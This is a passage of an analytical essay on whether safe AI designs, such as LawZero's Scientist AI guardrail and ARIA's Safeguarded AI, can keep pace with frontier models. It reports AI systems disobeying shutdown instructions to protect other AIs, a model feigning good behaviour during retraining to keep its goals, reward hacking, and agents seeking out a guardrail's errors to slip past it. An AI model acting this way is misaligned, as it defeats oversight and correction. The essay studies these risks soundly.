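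Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why the leaders' advantage may grow. Large developers had been doubling their spending on training computation about every two years, faster than anyone else. They also keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the biggest companies design their own chips, and their internal teams probably get these chips earlier and more cheaply than outside customers do. In the parity formula, secret methods and private chips increase $u$, the part of the frontier's progress that a safe design cannot use.

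The order in which designs reach a capability affects safety as well as sales. Pilz and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems or evading human control, will mostly appear first in the models of the largest investors. If those models use the frontier design, a safe design that reaches the same capability a year later offers no protection during that year. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their more advanced models to defend against weaker ones that others build later. That would help against an outside attacker, but it relies on the leading models being trustworthy, and people want safe designs because they doubt that those models are.

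The model is conceptual, and Pilz and colleagues make no claim about the real slope of the curves. They also describe conditions under which followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress adds almost no value and a cheap system is about as good as an expensive one. Followers can also avoid the cost of training if a leader sells access to its AI model or publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces.

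### Kokotajlo's dilemma

A safe design might fall behind because its developers have less money, or because being safe prevents it from using what makes frontier systems good. Kokotajlo (2019), in *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, argued for the second possibility. "Prosaic" alignment means making AI systems safe with the kinds of methods developers already use, without waiting for a deeper theory of intelligence.

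Kokotajlo began by conjecturing that the best AI systems will come from the best algorithms, trained towards the best objectives on the best data or in the best simulated environments, and that a system lacking any one of these will be much less competitive. A safety scheme usually prescribes its own objective. In a scheme called debate, for example, developers train AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge, hoping that the truth will be easier to defend than a falsehood.

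This leaves the developers with two plans. They can train a system for debate from scratch, but then they give up the best objectives and environments and, if the conjecture is right, end up with a weak system. Or they can train the most capable system they know how to build and then retrain it for debate. Kokotajlo thought the second plan would produce a system whose goals differ from its developers', and that the system might behave well during retraining only to keep those goals. He concluded that competitive safety schemes would have to deliberately create a misaligned system and then find a way to repair it.

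The first plan can fail even without the conjecture, because a safety scheme that needs people to intervene repeatedly during training will slow development whatever objective it uses. But the conjecture gives a reason, which the parity formula does not, to expect $u$ to be large and to stay large. A design tied to one training objective cannot adopt a better one when frontier systems do. Scientist AI is exposed to this problem to some degree, because its safety depends on never rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers.

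In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano described a third option, which was to train the capable system and the safe one jointly, so that each step of training improves both. He imagined an agent paired with a question-answerer that knows everything the agent knows. Kokotajlo asked whether this would be competitive. He used the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft*, and asked whether it would have played nearly as well if its developers had trained it to answer questions at the same time.

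Christiano split this into two questions, one about network size and one about training time. He thought it reasonably likely that a network that could both play and answer questions would need to be only slightly larger than one that could just play, because it would only have to report information it already had. He also thought joint training could probably find such a network in only slightly more time. Nobody had yet done the experiments to test either prediction.

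Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in the Alignment Newsletter in December 2019, thought that joint training made the dilemma much weaker. The extra cost might be only a fraction of the total, and the safe part would be present from the start instead of being added after the system had acquired its goals. He added that the question-answerer might need enormous resources, and that this was hard to predict.

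Kokotajlo also qualified his claim, writing that if the most capable systems turned out not to be agents, retraining them would not carry the risk he feared. At the time he doubted that training a system to predict text would reliably produce something without goals. According to a later update to the discussion, models trained this way were mostly fine in practice, and his doubt had been reasonable but too strong.

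That removes much of the second plan's danger when the model has been trained only to predict text. It applies less clearly to today's leading systems, because companies train them further with reinforcement learning. The conjecture about competitiveness stands either way. Joint training avoids it only by giving up on a separate safe system, since the safe part develops inside the frontier one.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

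The parity formula describes two designs whose developers work separately and share only general progress. If developers instead rebuilt a safe design from each new frontier model, it would gain most of the frontier's improvements, and $u$ would fall towards zero. The cost ratio would then depend on how much the safe parts add to the price of the underlying model, and on whether the result was still safe.

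The formula also measures the gap as a ratio, but some buyers care more about the difference in price. In the worked example, the ratio stayed at ten for three years while the difference fell from $900 a job to 90 cents. A company that needs one job a day, and has no use for a more capable system, could easily pay the extra 90 cents for the safer design. A company that spends its whole budget on AI and always wants more would still get only a tenth of the work for the same money.

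The formula takes as given that the frontier improves at the rate $f$ and that its price leaves out the harm it might do. Both depend partly on decisions by companies and governments. They could slow the frontier, which would lower $f$, or make its developers pay for the risks they create, which would raise the price that a safe design has to match.

Finally, the formula holds both rates constant. Coal power also improved quickly for decades, then stopped improving. If the frontier stopped improving in the same way while the safe design's cost kept falling tenfold a year, a tenfold gap would close in one year.

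## The case for building safe designs on frontier models

Developers who build a safe design out of frontier models get a better component each time a leading company releases a new model. They need money for the safety work and time to fit it to the latest model, but they no longer need to match everything the leading companies spend.

Developers can build a safe design on a frontier model by retraining the model towards a different objective, putting a separate system in front of it to block harmful actions, or giving it tools whose results people can check without trusting the model.

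### What each kind of reuse passes on

Retraining takes a model that has already learned a great deal about language and the world and trains it further on a new objective. OpenAI did this with RLHF when it turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A safety researcher could retrain the same kind of model to give accurate probabilities, for example.

The stage at which a researcher takes over the model matters. According to LawZero's *The Scientist AI*, a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but reinforcement learning, training to follow instructions or the software around it can easily make it goal-directed. That would make a model that has been through only the first stage of training the best starting point. But Yoshua Bengio argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a model trained to imitate people also picks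 up human drives such as self-preservation. He pointed to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He thought reinforcement learning alone does not easily explain this behaviour, whereas protecting others like oneself is very human.

Retraining also requires the model's parameters, which outsiders can get only for openly released models. A guardrail is a separate system that judges another AI system's outputs or proposed actions and can block them. Its developers need to see what the model proposes to do and be able to stop it, but they do not need to obtain or change the model's parameters. Buyers keep all of the frontier model's abilities except where the guardrail intervenes. However, the guardrail requires extra computation and blocks some harmless actions by mistake.

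AI companies already add filters of this kind to standard systems as safeguards. LawZero wants the guardrail itself to be a safe design. A guardrail trained differently might avoid the shared weaknesses that Dung and Mai found in existing safeguards.

Proof checkers work because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a sequence of steps that follow fixed rules, and a small program called a kernel can confirm every step, regardless of who or what found the proof. A frontier model can therefore do the difficult search while people trust only the kernel, which stays the same when a better model arrives. Of the three kinds of reuse, this one passes on frontier progress most directly. But it guarantees only the properties that somebody has written down in mathematical form, and it covers only what the model produced, such as a piece of software, without making the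 model itself any safer.

### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) rebuilt its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around this last idea. The programme's first plan, published in early 2024, had three parts. One group would write mathematical tools for describing a system and specifying what it must not do. A machine-learning team would develop specialised AI systems that could use those tools. A third group would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its work.

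In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA stopped choosing the machine-learning team. David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, had also exceeded his expectations. He was reacting to a run of four or five models rather than a single surprising release.

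He now expected that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive "by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable than when the programme began. He already thought it more likely than not that he would select none of the applicants. He realised he could cancel the process only when ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped it immediately.

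Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann explains that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to the tools. These were originally for checking the control of physical systems, but they are now also supposed to cover software, computer hardware, groups of interacting AI agents and scientific models.

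Dalrymple also expected the tools to improve the frontier models. AI companies need new and difficult tasks to train on, and ARIA will release its toolkit openly. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may find ways to pass without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. This is much harder when the model must supply a proof, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the tested ones. If models trained on such tasks get better at writing proofs, the tools will become more useful too.

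Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. It would protect connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the open internet instead of dedicated wires. AI is making these connections easier to attack. A decade earlier, a programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency, had shown that formally verified software can withstand determined attackers. Its successes included seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attack on real systems, including a helicopter. The proofs took more work to write as systems grew, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

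Her thesis extends the principle to systems too complicated for an ordinary proof. Suppose a neural network controls a power grid and the operators want to know that the grid will stay stable. If this is too hard to prove directly, mathematicians can look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like the energy of a ball rolling into a bowl. If it always falls as the system runs, the system must settle down. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless for a large system, but an AI system can learn one, and checking that it has the required property takes far less work than finding it.

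The people using these methods still have to get the specification right. Ammann notes that as AI systems take over the proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them, so people have to examine both carefully. She leaves open how much AI can contribute, since that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are. ARIA is watching whether it can assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

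The ARIA case is good evidence that a safety programme can save money by waiting for frontier abilities. It is weaker evidence that those abilities are already sufficient, because Dalrymple was making a forecast. Ammann supports the forecast with an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. However, the experiment tested ordinary programming, which is easier than formal verification.

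Frontier progress made the tools more powerful, but it also made it harder to require anyone to use them. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that frontier progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency also dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity.

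### How Scientist AI would work

LawZero still wants to build a different kind of AI system, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

The Predictor would learn from the same raw text as today's language models, but LawZero would first sort it into two forms. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts about the world. Nearly everything else goes in as a "communication act", a record that a certain person wrote certain words in a certain place at a certain time. For example, a web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that its author made this claim. *Safety from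 Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, LawZero's July 2026 paper, calls this sorting contextualization.

The Predictor is then trained to explain these records. When someone has made a claim, the Predictor must also estimate the probability that the claim is true, since its truth is one possible reason the person made it. People might say the Earth is flat because it is, but Bengio points out that a group of people with false beliefs is a better explanation, given everything else we know about the planet. Users can then query the Predictor about the world, whereas he argues that an ordinary language model can only give the reply a person would be likely to make.

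In mathematical terms, the Predictor's answer $Q$ should approximate a Bayesian posterior,

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $y$ is the statement, $x$ is its context, $D_n$ is the sorted data and $P_0$ is the prior, the set of probabilities assumed before seeing any data. The prior favours explanations that are short to describe. For harder questions, a further component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much like the steps in a sketch of a proof. The Predictor gives each one a probability, and the system averages over several such explanations.

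The Predictor only answers questions. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to ask it and what to do with the answers, and LawZero wants the rules for those decisions to be explicit so that people can audit them. Before it releases an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. If $H$ is some harm that the designers have specified, it calculates

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}), \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

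and withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a chosen threshold. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and also estimates a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7. The Scaffold treats the risk as much too high and returns no prediction.

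The guardrail can also make the same comparison for another company's AI agent. It estimates the chance of harm if the agent carries out a proposed action and the chance if the agent does something safe instead.

The July 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that defeats its own guardrail. It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of $H$ beyond a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The main theorem is

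$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}} .$$

The paper groups randomly initialised Predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian ones, and defines $R_{\text{shell}}$ as the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that a serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, a mental-health chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudged 100 crucial moments in each user's conversation. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it does not directly push the Predictor towards dangerous ones.

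The theorem takes only a few lines of algebra, but its assumptions are hard to check because nobody can calculate $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ directly. The chatbot example assumes that errors are independent only for illustration. The theorem does not rely on that assumption, and errors with a common cause could be far more likely. Researchers could refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor.

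### How much of the frontier Scientist AI can reuse

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI is very close to the current way of building AI and would not take a decade to build. It could use the same network architectures, training and scaling techniques, and raw text as ordinary language models. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the research programme, he stressed that it would use all of the data behind current frontier models, including everyday writing as well as scientific results. In terms of the parity formula, the safe design would share most of the frontier's progress.

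Reusing methods costs less than starting from nothing but much more than reusing a finished model. A Predictor trained from scratch would need its own frontier-sized training run in every generation. Retraining an existing model would avoid most of that cost, but the safety argument relies on dangerous Predictors being rare among randomly initialised ones, and a model that has already learned to imitate people is not randomly initialised.

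Bengio has always expected to need outside resources. LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers, and planned to use open-source AI models in training its system. In remarks that TRT World relayed from *The Guardian*, Bengio said he aimed to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. He considered that scale essential because, in his view, a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

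His reason is that a clever agent can search for the guardrail's mistakes, and every neural network makes some. If developers train the two separately and the agent is much more capable, it can find actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, just as people find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training. Part of his remedy is for the Predictor to estimate how reliable its answer is and reject the question when the answer would be too unreliable. In the longer term, he wants to avoid this mismatch in capability by deriving the agent from the Predictor. The Scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose accordingly.

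LawZero has secured some of the resources for this work. In February 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the Canadian government had signed a letter of intent and that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff. In September, according to BetaKit, the Canadian and German governments committed CAD 300 million, which LawZero will use to expand its research team, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

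LawZero's funding is large for a safety project, but Alexander expected training GPT-6 alone to cost tens of billions of dollars. LawZero can use the money to test its method on smaller models, but a guardrail that matches the best agents will probably need either help from a frontier company or far more public money.

Little public evidence exists so far about how capable Scientist AI would be. The July 2026 paper is theoretical. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm, and its claims about accuracy hold in the limit of ample data and computing power. LawZero announced the paper as showing that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, with no trade-off. That claim is about what training rewards, and a system with well-designed training rewards can still need far more computation than its rivals to reach the same accuracy. LawZero plans to demonstrate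 its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, beginning with a guardrail for models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Those products should directly test Dung and Mai's expectation that systems trained this way will be substantially less capable.

Frontier progress has changed LawZero's plans as well as ARIA's. In CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, Bengio said that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals because AI systems were becoming more capable and harder to control sooner than he had expected. He now wants to show quickly that a different way of training AI can avoid reward hacking.

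### An overhead and a refitting delay

A safe design that developers build separately from frontier models can fall further behind them every year. If developers instead rebuild the design from each new frontier model, it trails by the overhead (the extra cost of the safe parts) and the refitting delay (the time needed to adapt those parts to the new model), neither of which has to grow as the frontier advances.

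The delay can still cost a good deal of capability. A common way to measure what AI agents can do is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every $D$ months and refitting takes $d$ months, the frontier's horizon is longer than the safe design's by a factor of

$$2^{d/D}.$$

If the length of tasks the frontier can handle doubles every four months and refitting the safe design takes six months, the safe design lags by a factor of $2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. When the frontier can handle ten-hour tasks, the safe design can handle tasks of about three and a half hours.

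| Refitting delay | Factor if horizons double every 4 months | Factor if horizons double every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | 8.0 | 2.8 |

A separate design that started level with the frontier, but whose time horizon doubled every eight months while the frontier's doubled every four, would trail by a factor of 8 after two years and 64 after four. The refitted design would still trail by a factor of 2.8, although the gap in hours would keep growing. A year after the frontier reached ten hours, it would reach 80 and the refitted design would reach 28.

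The overhead of a safe design usually matters less than the delay. If the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, a design that costs 10% more is about 15 days behind, and one that costs twice as much is less than four months behind. A six-month refit therefore sets a developer back further than doubling the cost would. Overheads can also shrink as models grow, which happened with the concept layer in Madsen and colleagues' readable models.

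A guardrail's overhead depends on how much computation the agent does between checks. LawZero's rule requires two predictions for each proposed action, one for acting and one for the safe alternative. If an agent spends 20 times as much computation on choosing an action as the guardrail spends on each prediction, the guardrail adds 10% to the agent's computation. If the guardrail has to reason at length through the Explainer, it could use as much computation as the agent.

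This argument assumes that refitting a design takes about as long for each new generation of models. That is most plausible for proof checkers, since the old kernel can check a new model's proofs on the day the model comes out. LawZero could probably reuse its sorted text from one generation to the next, but a Predictor trained from scratch would still need a full training run. If the safety work becomes harder as models become more capable, the delay will grow and the design will again fall further behind the frontier.

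A refitting delay is also a safety problem for guardrails, whereas for other safe designs it only means that customers get an older system. If a guardrail arrives six months late, the newest agents are supervised until then by one built for their predecessors, which by Bengio's standard is not smart enough to watch them. The company that owns the new agent can avoid this by giving the guardrail's developers access before release, or by delaying the release until the guardrail is ready.

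## The case that trailing designs can win where buyers need no more capability

Bengio's standard requires a guardrail to be at least as smart as the agent it watches, but a system that checks invoices only has to be good enough for that task. Once a safe design reaches that level, it can compete for the work, however far ahead the frontier is.

Performance oversupply occurs when the leading product offers more than most buyers can use, so they choose on other grounds. The business scholar Clayton Christensen developed the idea from the history of computer disk drives. Smaller drives displaced the established ones while those were still improving quickly, whereas coal power had stopped getting cheaper by the time solar caught up with it.

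### Disk drives that outgrew their buyers

For *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen collected the specifications of every disk drive model introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994 to test whether leading firms failed because they could not keep up with the technology. The industry was moving fast, with the price of a megabyte falling 47% for each doubling of the total capacity shipped, a far higher learning rate than solar's. But established firms led every improvement that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, however difficult it was. They lost to smaller drives that mostly used standard parts and were worse by those customers' measures.

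In 1981, for example, makers of minicomputers (machines that stood beside a desk) used drives with 8-inch disks. The new 5.25-inch drives looked like a poor substitute:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Cost per drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

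Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes and had no use for the smaller drive. Makers of desktop personal computers, who were just starting out, wanted a light drive that cost $2,000, even though each megabyte cost four times as much.

Christensen then compared the capacity buyers used, measured by the disk space in a median-priced computer of each type, with the capacity drive makers offered, measured by the average capacity of new drives of each size. Disk space in mainframes, the largest business computers, grew by 15% a year, while the capacity of 14-inch drives grew by 22%. Disk space in minicomputers grew by 25% a year, and the capacity of 8-inch drives by over 40%. Disk space in desktops also grew by 25% a year, and the capacity of 5.25-inch drives by about 50%.

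Drive capacity grew faster than buyers' needs in every market, so a small drive that began in a niche eventually had enough capacity for larger computers. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives could serve the cheaper mainframes and began to replace 14-inch drives in them. None of the companies that made 14-inch drives survived in the industry.

A later chapter of the book, *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, explains how performance oversupply gives a challenger this opening. By 1988, the average 3.5-inch drive held as much as a mainstream desktop computer needed. The average 5.25-inch drive held nearly four times as much, but desktop makers had little use for the extra capacity. The 3.5-inch drive's share of sales rose from under 1% in 1985 to 60% in 1989, although it cost about 20% more per megabyte and computer makers were in a fierce price war. They wanted the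 smaller drive because it let them build smaller computers.

Drives then became small enough for buyers too. In 1986 buyers would pay an extra $4.72 for each cubic inch that a drive maker saved, but by 1989 they would pay only six cents. They began to compare drives on reliability and, once failures were rare enough, on price. Christensen found a similar order in hydraulic excavators, executive education and diabetes care. In *Patterns in the evolution of product competition* (1997), he describes buyers who choose products first by what they can do, then by reliability, convenience and finally price.

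A safe design would probably do best in the middle of that sequence. Buyers who still need more capability will take the frontier design, and buyers who care only about price will reject a design with a high cost ratio. Buyers comparing reliability might prefer a system that does not mislead them or delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against harm to other people.

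The challengers also needed customers while they were still behind. Seagate, a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, showed working 3.5-inch prototypes to its desktop customers in early 1985. The prototypes held 20 megabytes, but the customers wanted 40 to 60, and Seagate cancelled the project. A newer company, Conner Peripherals, sold 3.5-inch drives mainly for portable computers, whose makers accepted less capacity in return for low weight and ruggedness. Its first-year sales were $113 million. Safe AI designs similarly need buyers who want safety enough to accept less capability now.

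Christensen's wider theory, that challengers of this kind displace leading firms, is more controversial than his disk-drive data. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, he blamed the theory's weak statistical support on blunt measures and argued that detailed case histories support it. Stratechery's *What Clayton Christensen Got Wrong* objects that his examples come from purchases by businesses, not consumers. This objection weakens the case for trailing designs more for chatbots that people buy for themselves than for systems that companies buy.

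A safe design also does not need to drive incumbents out of the market. *Disruptive Timing*, a game-theoretic study, models an incumbent firm that lets an entrant take part of the market, switches to the entrant's technology once it has improved, and then shares the market. If a frontier company switched to a safe design in this way, safety would benefit as much as if the company had lost its customers to that design.

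### Why a worse and dearer product can win

The strategy scholar Ron Adner explained the pattern in 2002 with a model of demand in which a product is useless to a buyer if it performs below some minimum level. Above that level, each gain is worth less to the buyer than the one before. Two products far above the minimum are therefore worth nearly the same to the buyer, and the cheaper one can win even if it performs worse.

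A safe design will often be the dearer product, so it also has to offer something that buyers value. Let $b$ be the amount a buyer would pay for the safe design's other advantages, such as its reliability. The buyer prefers it when

$$b > \left[v(q_f) - v(q_s)\right] + \left[p_s - p_f\right],$$

where $v(q)$ is what a level of capability $q$ is worth to the buyer, $p$ is the price, and the subscripts $f$ and $s$ stand for the frontier and safe designs. The first bracket is the value of the capability that the buyer gives up, and the second is the extra price.

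Suppose a job is worth $100 \times (1 - 1/m)$ dollars, where $m$ is the system's capability as a multiple of the buyer's minimum. The safe design has twice the minimum capability and the frontier design has 16 times, so the job is worth $50 with the safe design and about $94 with the frontier design. The safe design also costs $10 more. The buyer would pay $20 for its reliability, but that is less than the $44 in lost value plus the extra $10, so the buyer chooses the frontier design.

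If both designs then improve eightfold, the safe design reaches 16 times the minimum and is worth about $94, while the frontier design reaches 128 times and is worth about $99. A buyer who chooses the safe design now gives up $5 of capability and pays $10 more, but gets reliability worth $20. The buyer therefore chooses the safe design, even though the frontier is still eight times ahead.

Oversupply shrinks only the first bracket. The extra price remains, and frontier companies can raise it by selling a smaller, cheaper standard model that is just good enough for the buyer. At that level of capability, the safe design is more expensive by the full cost ratio. In *Disruptive Technologies and the Emergence of Competition*, Adner and Peter Zemsky find that the threat to an established technology depends partly on whether firms can charge different customers different prices. A frontier company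 that charges security teams high prices but sells invoice checking almost at cost would be hard to displace from the invoice-checking market.

### Solid-state drives and hard disks

More recently, solid-state drives have displaced hard disks in computer storage despite remaining more expensive. A hard disk stores data on spinning magnetic platters, while a solid-state drive stores it on flash memory chips and has no moving parts. Both became much cheaper, but flash did not close the price gap. Our World in Data's *Historical price of solid-state drives* (2024), a price series for 2013 to 2023, describes flash as an alternative to disk drives at a greater cost per megabyte.

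The gap is large even between the big drives that data centres buy. VDURA, a storage company, tracks the prices of 30-terabyte drives, and Notebookcheck reported a later update of its index. The prices work out as follows:

| Date | Solid-state, per gigabyte | Hard disk, per gigabyte | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 10 cents | 1.6 cents | 6.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 37 cents | 2.2 cents | 16.4 |
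| Later in 2026 | 75 cents | 4.1 cents | 18.6 |

Both prices rose over this period because AI data centres were buying so much storage. The ratio had peaked at 23.2 in the first quarter of 2026. Coughlin (2026) reports in *Forbes* that solid-state prices rose by almost 24% in three weeks that March. VDURA has an interest in the comparison, since it presents the gap as a risk for customers who rely only on flash, but the ratio was already sixfold before the surge, which is far from parity.

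Laptop makers had switched to solid-state drives long before then. The drives find data much faster, use less power and survive knocks that could ruin a spinning disk. Laptops also need only modest storage. At the rates for the second quarter of 2025, 500 gigabytes would cost about $51 on flash and $8 on disk, a difference of $43 on a machine that might cost $1,000. A data centre that needed a thousand 30-terabyte drives would pay about $2.6 million more for flash. The price ratio is the same for both buyers, but the laptop maker buys so little storage per machine that it can easily ignore the difference, while the data centre can't.

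The $43 is only an illustration, because laptop drives have their own prices. It probably overstates the difference. Even a small hard disk needs a motor, a case and a moving arm, so its price does not fall in proportion to its capacity. Floppy disks spread for a related reason. Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) notes that they never had the lowest price per unit of capacity, but their low price per drive made disk storage affordable to ordinary people.

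Falling prices help a safe AI design in the same way, as when its extra price fell from $900 a job to 90 cents even though it still cost ten times as much as the alternative. Rising prices have the opposite effect. At the later 2026 rates, the same 500 gigabytes would cost about $356 more on flash.

### Catching up with the buyer's need

In the parity formula, the safe design had to improve faster than the frontier. To satisfy a particular buyer, it only has to improve faster than that buyer's need. If the need is $N_0$ today and grows at a rate $n$, and the safe design's capability is $q_0$ and grows at a rate $g$, the two meet after

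$$T = \frac{\ln(N_0/q_0)}{g - n}$$

years. The frontier's capability and its rate of improvement do not appear.

Suppose the frontier design can complete tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, the safe design can complete 2-hour tasks, and both time horizons double every four months. A buyer needs a system that can handle 8-hour tasks, and this requirement doubles every year. After one year, the safe design's horizon has doubled three times, to 16 hours, and the buyer's requirement has doubled once, also to 16 hours. The safe design is now good enough for this buyer, even though the frontier design has reached 128 hours and is still eight times ahead.

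| Growth of the buyer's need | Time until the safe design meets it | Safe design's horizon then | Frontier's horizon then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| Doubles every year | 12 months | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Doubles every 6 months | 24 months | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| Doubles every 4 months | Never | – | – |

The bottom row is the original objection with the buyer's need in place of the frontier. It would apply if people found a use for every new capability as soon as it arrived. In the minicomputer and desktop markets, disk capacity grew nearly twice as fast as the capacity buyers needed, but AI buyers' needs may not lag behind capability in the same way.

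Buyers with greater needs wait longer. If needs double every year, someone who needs 32-hour tasks today waits two years instead of one, and someone who needs 128-hour tasks waits three. The safe design would take over the market in stages, as small disk drives did.

In the example, frontier designs met the buyer's need six months ago, so they will have been the only option for 18 months by the time the safe design is ready. By then the buyer may have trained staff and written software around a frontier design. Switching to a safe design that is only good enough might not be worth the cost, unless it works with the same software.

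An 8-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate is not good enough for a buyer who needs nearly all 8-hour tasks done correctly. That buyer may still want a better system long after the 50% horizon has passed 8 hours, and may get the necessary reliability sooner from the frontier design.

### Thresholds and contests

Oversupply can happen only in tasks where performance can be good enough, such as transcribing a meeting, translating a manual or checking an invoice. Once a system does the task correctly, a more capable one adds little.

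Success in a contest depends on being better than a rival. A company defending its network has to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and if the attacker's AI system improves, last year's defence may no longer be enough. A trading firm profits from a mispriced share only if it notices the error before other traders do. A laboratory that makes a discovery second may get neither the patent nor the credit.

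A simple model of contests gives each side a chance of winning in proportion to its strength. In the example above, the safe design's chance against the frontier design is

$$\frac{2}{2+16} = \frac{16}{16+128} = \frac{1}{9},$$

or about 11%, both now and a year from now. The same eightfold improvement that made the safe design good enough for the ordinary buyer does nothing for its chances in a contest. Real contests may be harsher, since a small advantage in trading can take the whole profit.

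Many organisations have both kinds of work. A bank can use a safe design to answer customers' questions about their accounts, but it may want the best available system to detect fraud, because the fraudsters will be using good systems too. Even when buyers compete with each other, not all of their work is a contest. The desktop computer makers were competing fiercely, but they gave up the larger drive's extra capacity because their customers did not need it. Extra capability becomes worth buying when it improves something that the buyer's customers care about when choosing between sellers.

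### What happens to the frontier

If the danger comes from the most capable systems, it can remain even after a safe design wins the ordinary market. In the example, a system with a 128-hour horizon exists after one year whether it has a thousand customers or a million. Pilz and colleagues expected dangerous capabilities to appear first in models from the developers that invest the most, and those developers could use such a model for their own research without selling it.

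Safer designs that won the ordinary market would still reduce the risks that grow with use. If a standard AI agent occasionally deletes a customer's records or leaks private data, moving most customers to a safer design prevents most of those accidents. It does much less to protect against a single system that escapes its developers' control, or a developer who uses an AI system to gain power over everyone else.

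Supporters of safe designs can reply that ordinary customers help pay for frontier development, so if those customers leave, frontier companies have less to spend on the next generation of models. Adner and Zemsky find that prices fall when a new technology moves from its niche into the main market, so frontier companies might earn less even from the customers they keep.

Lost revenue could slow the frontier only modestly, though. Alexander roughly estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power equals a lead of one to two years. If lost revenue halved the computing power that a frontier company could afford, the company would fall about four to seven months behind its earlier schedule. A company whose budget stopped growing would fall further behind every year, but investors or governments might cover the shortfall if they cared more about having the best system than about ordinary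 sales.

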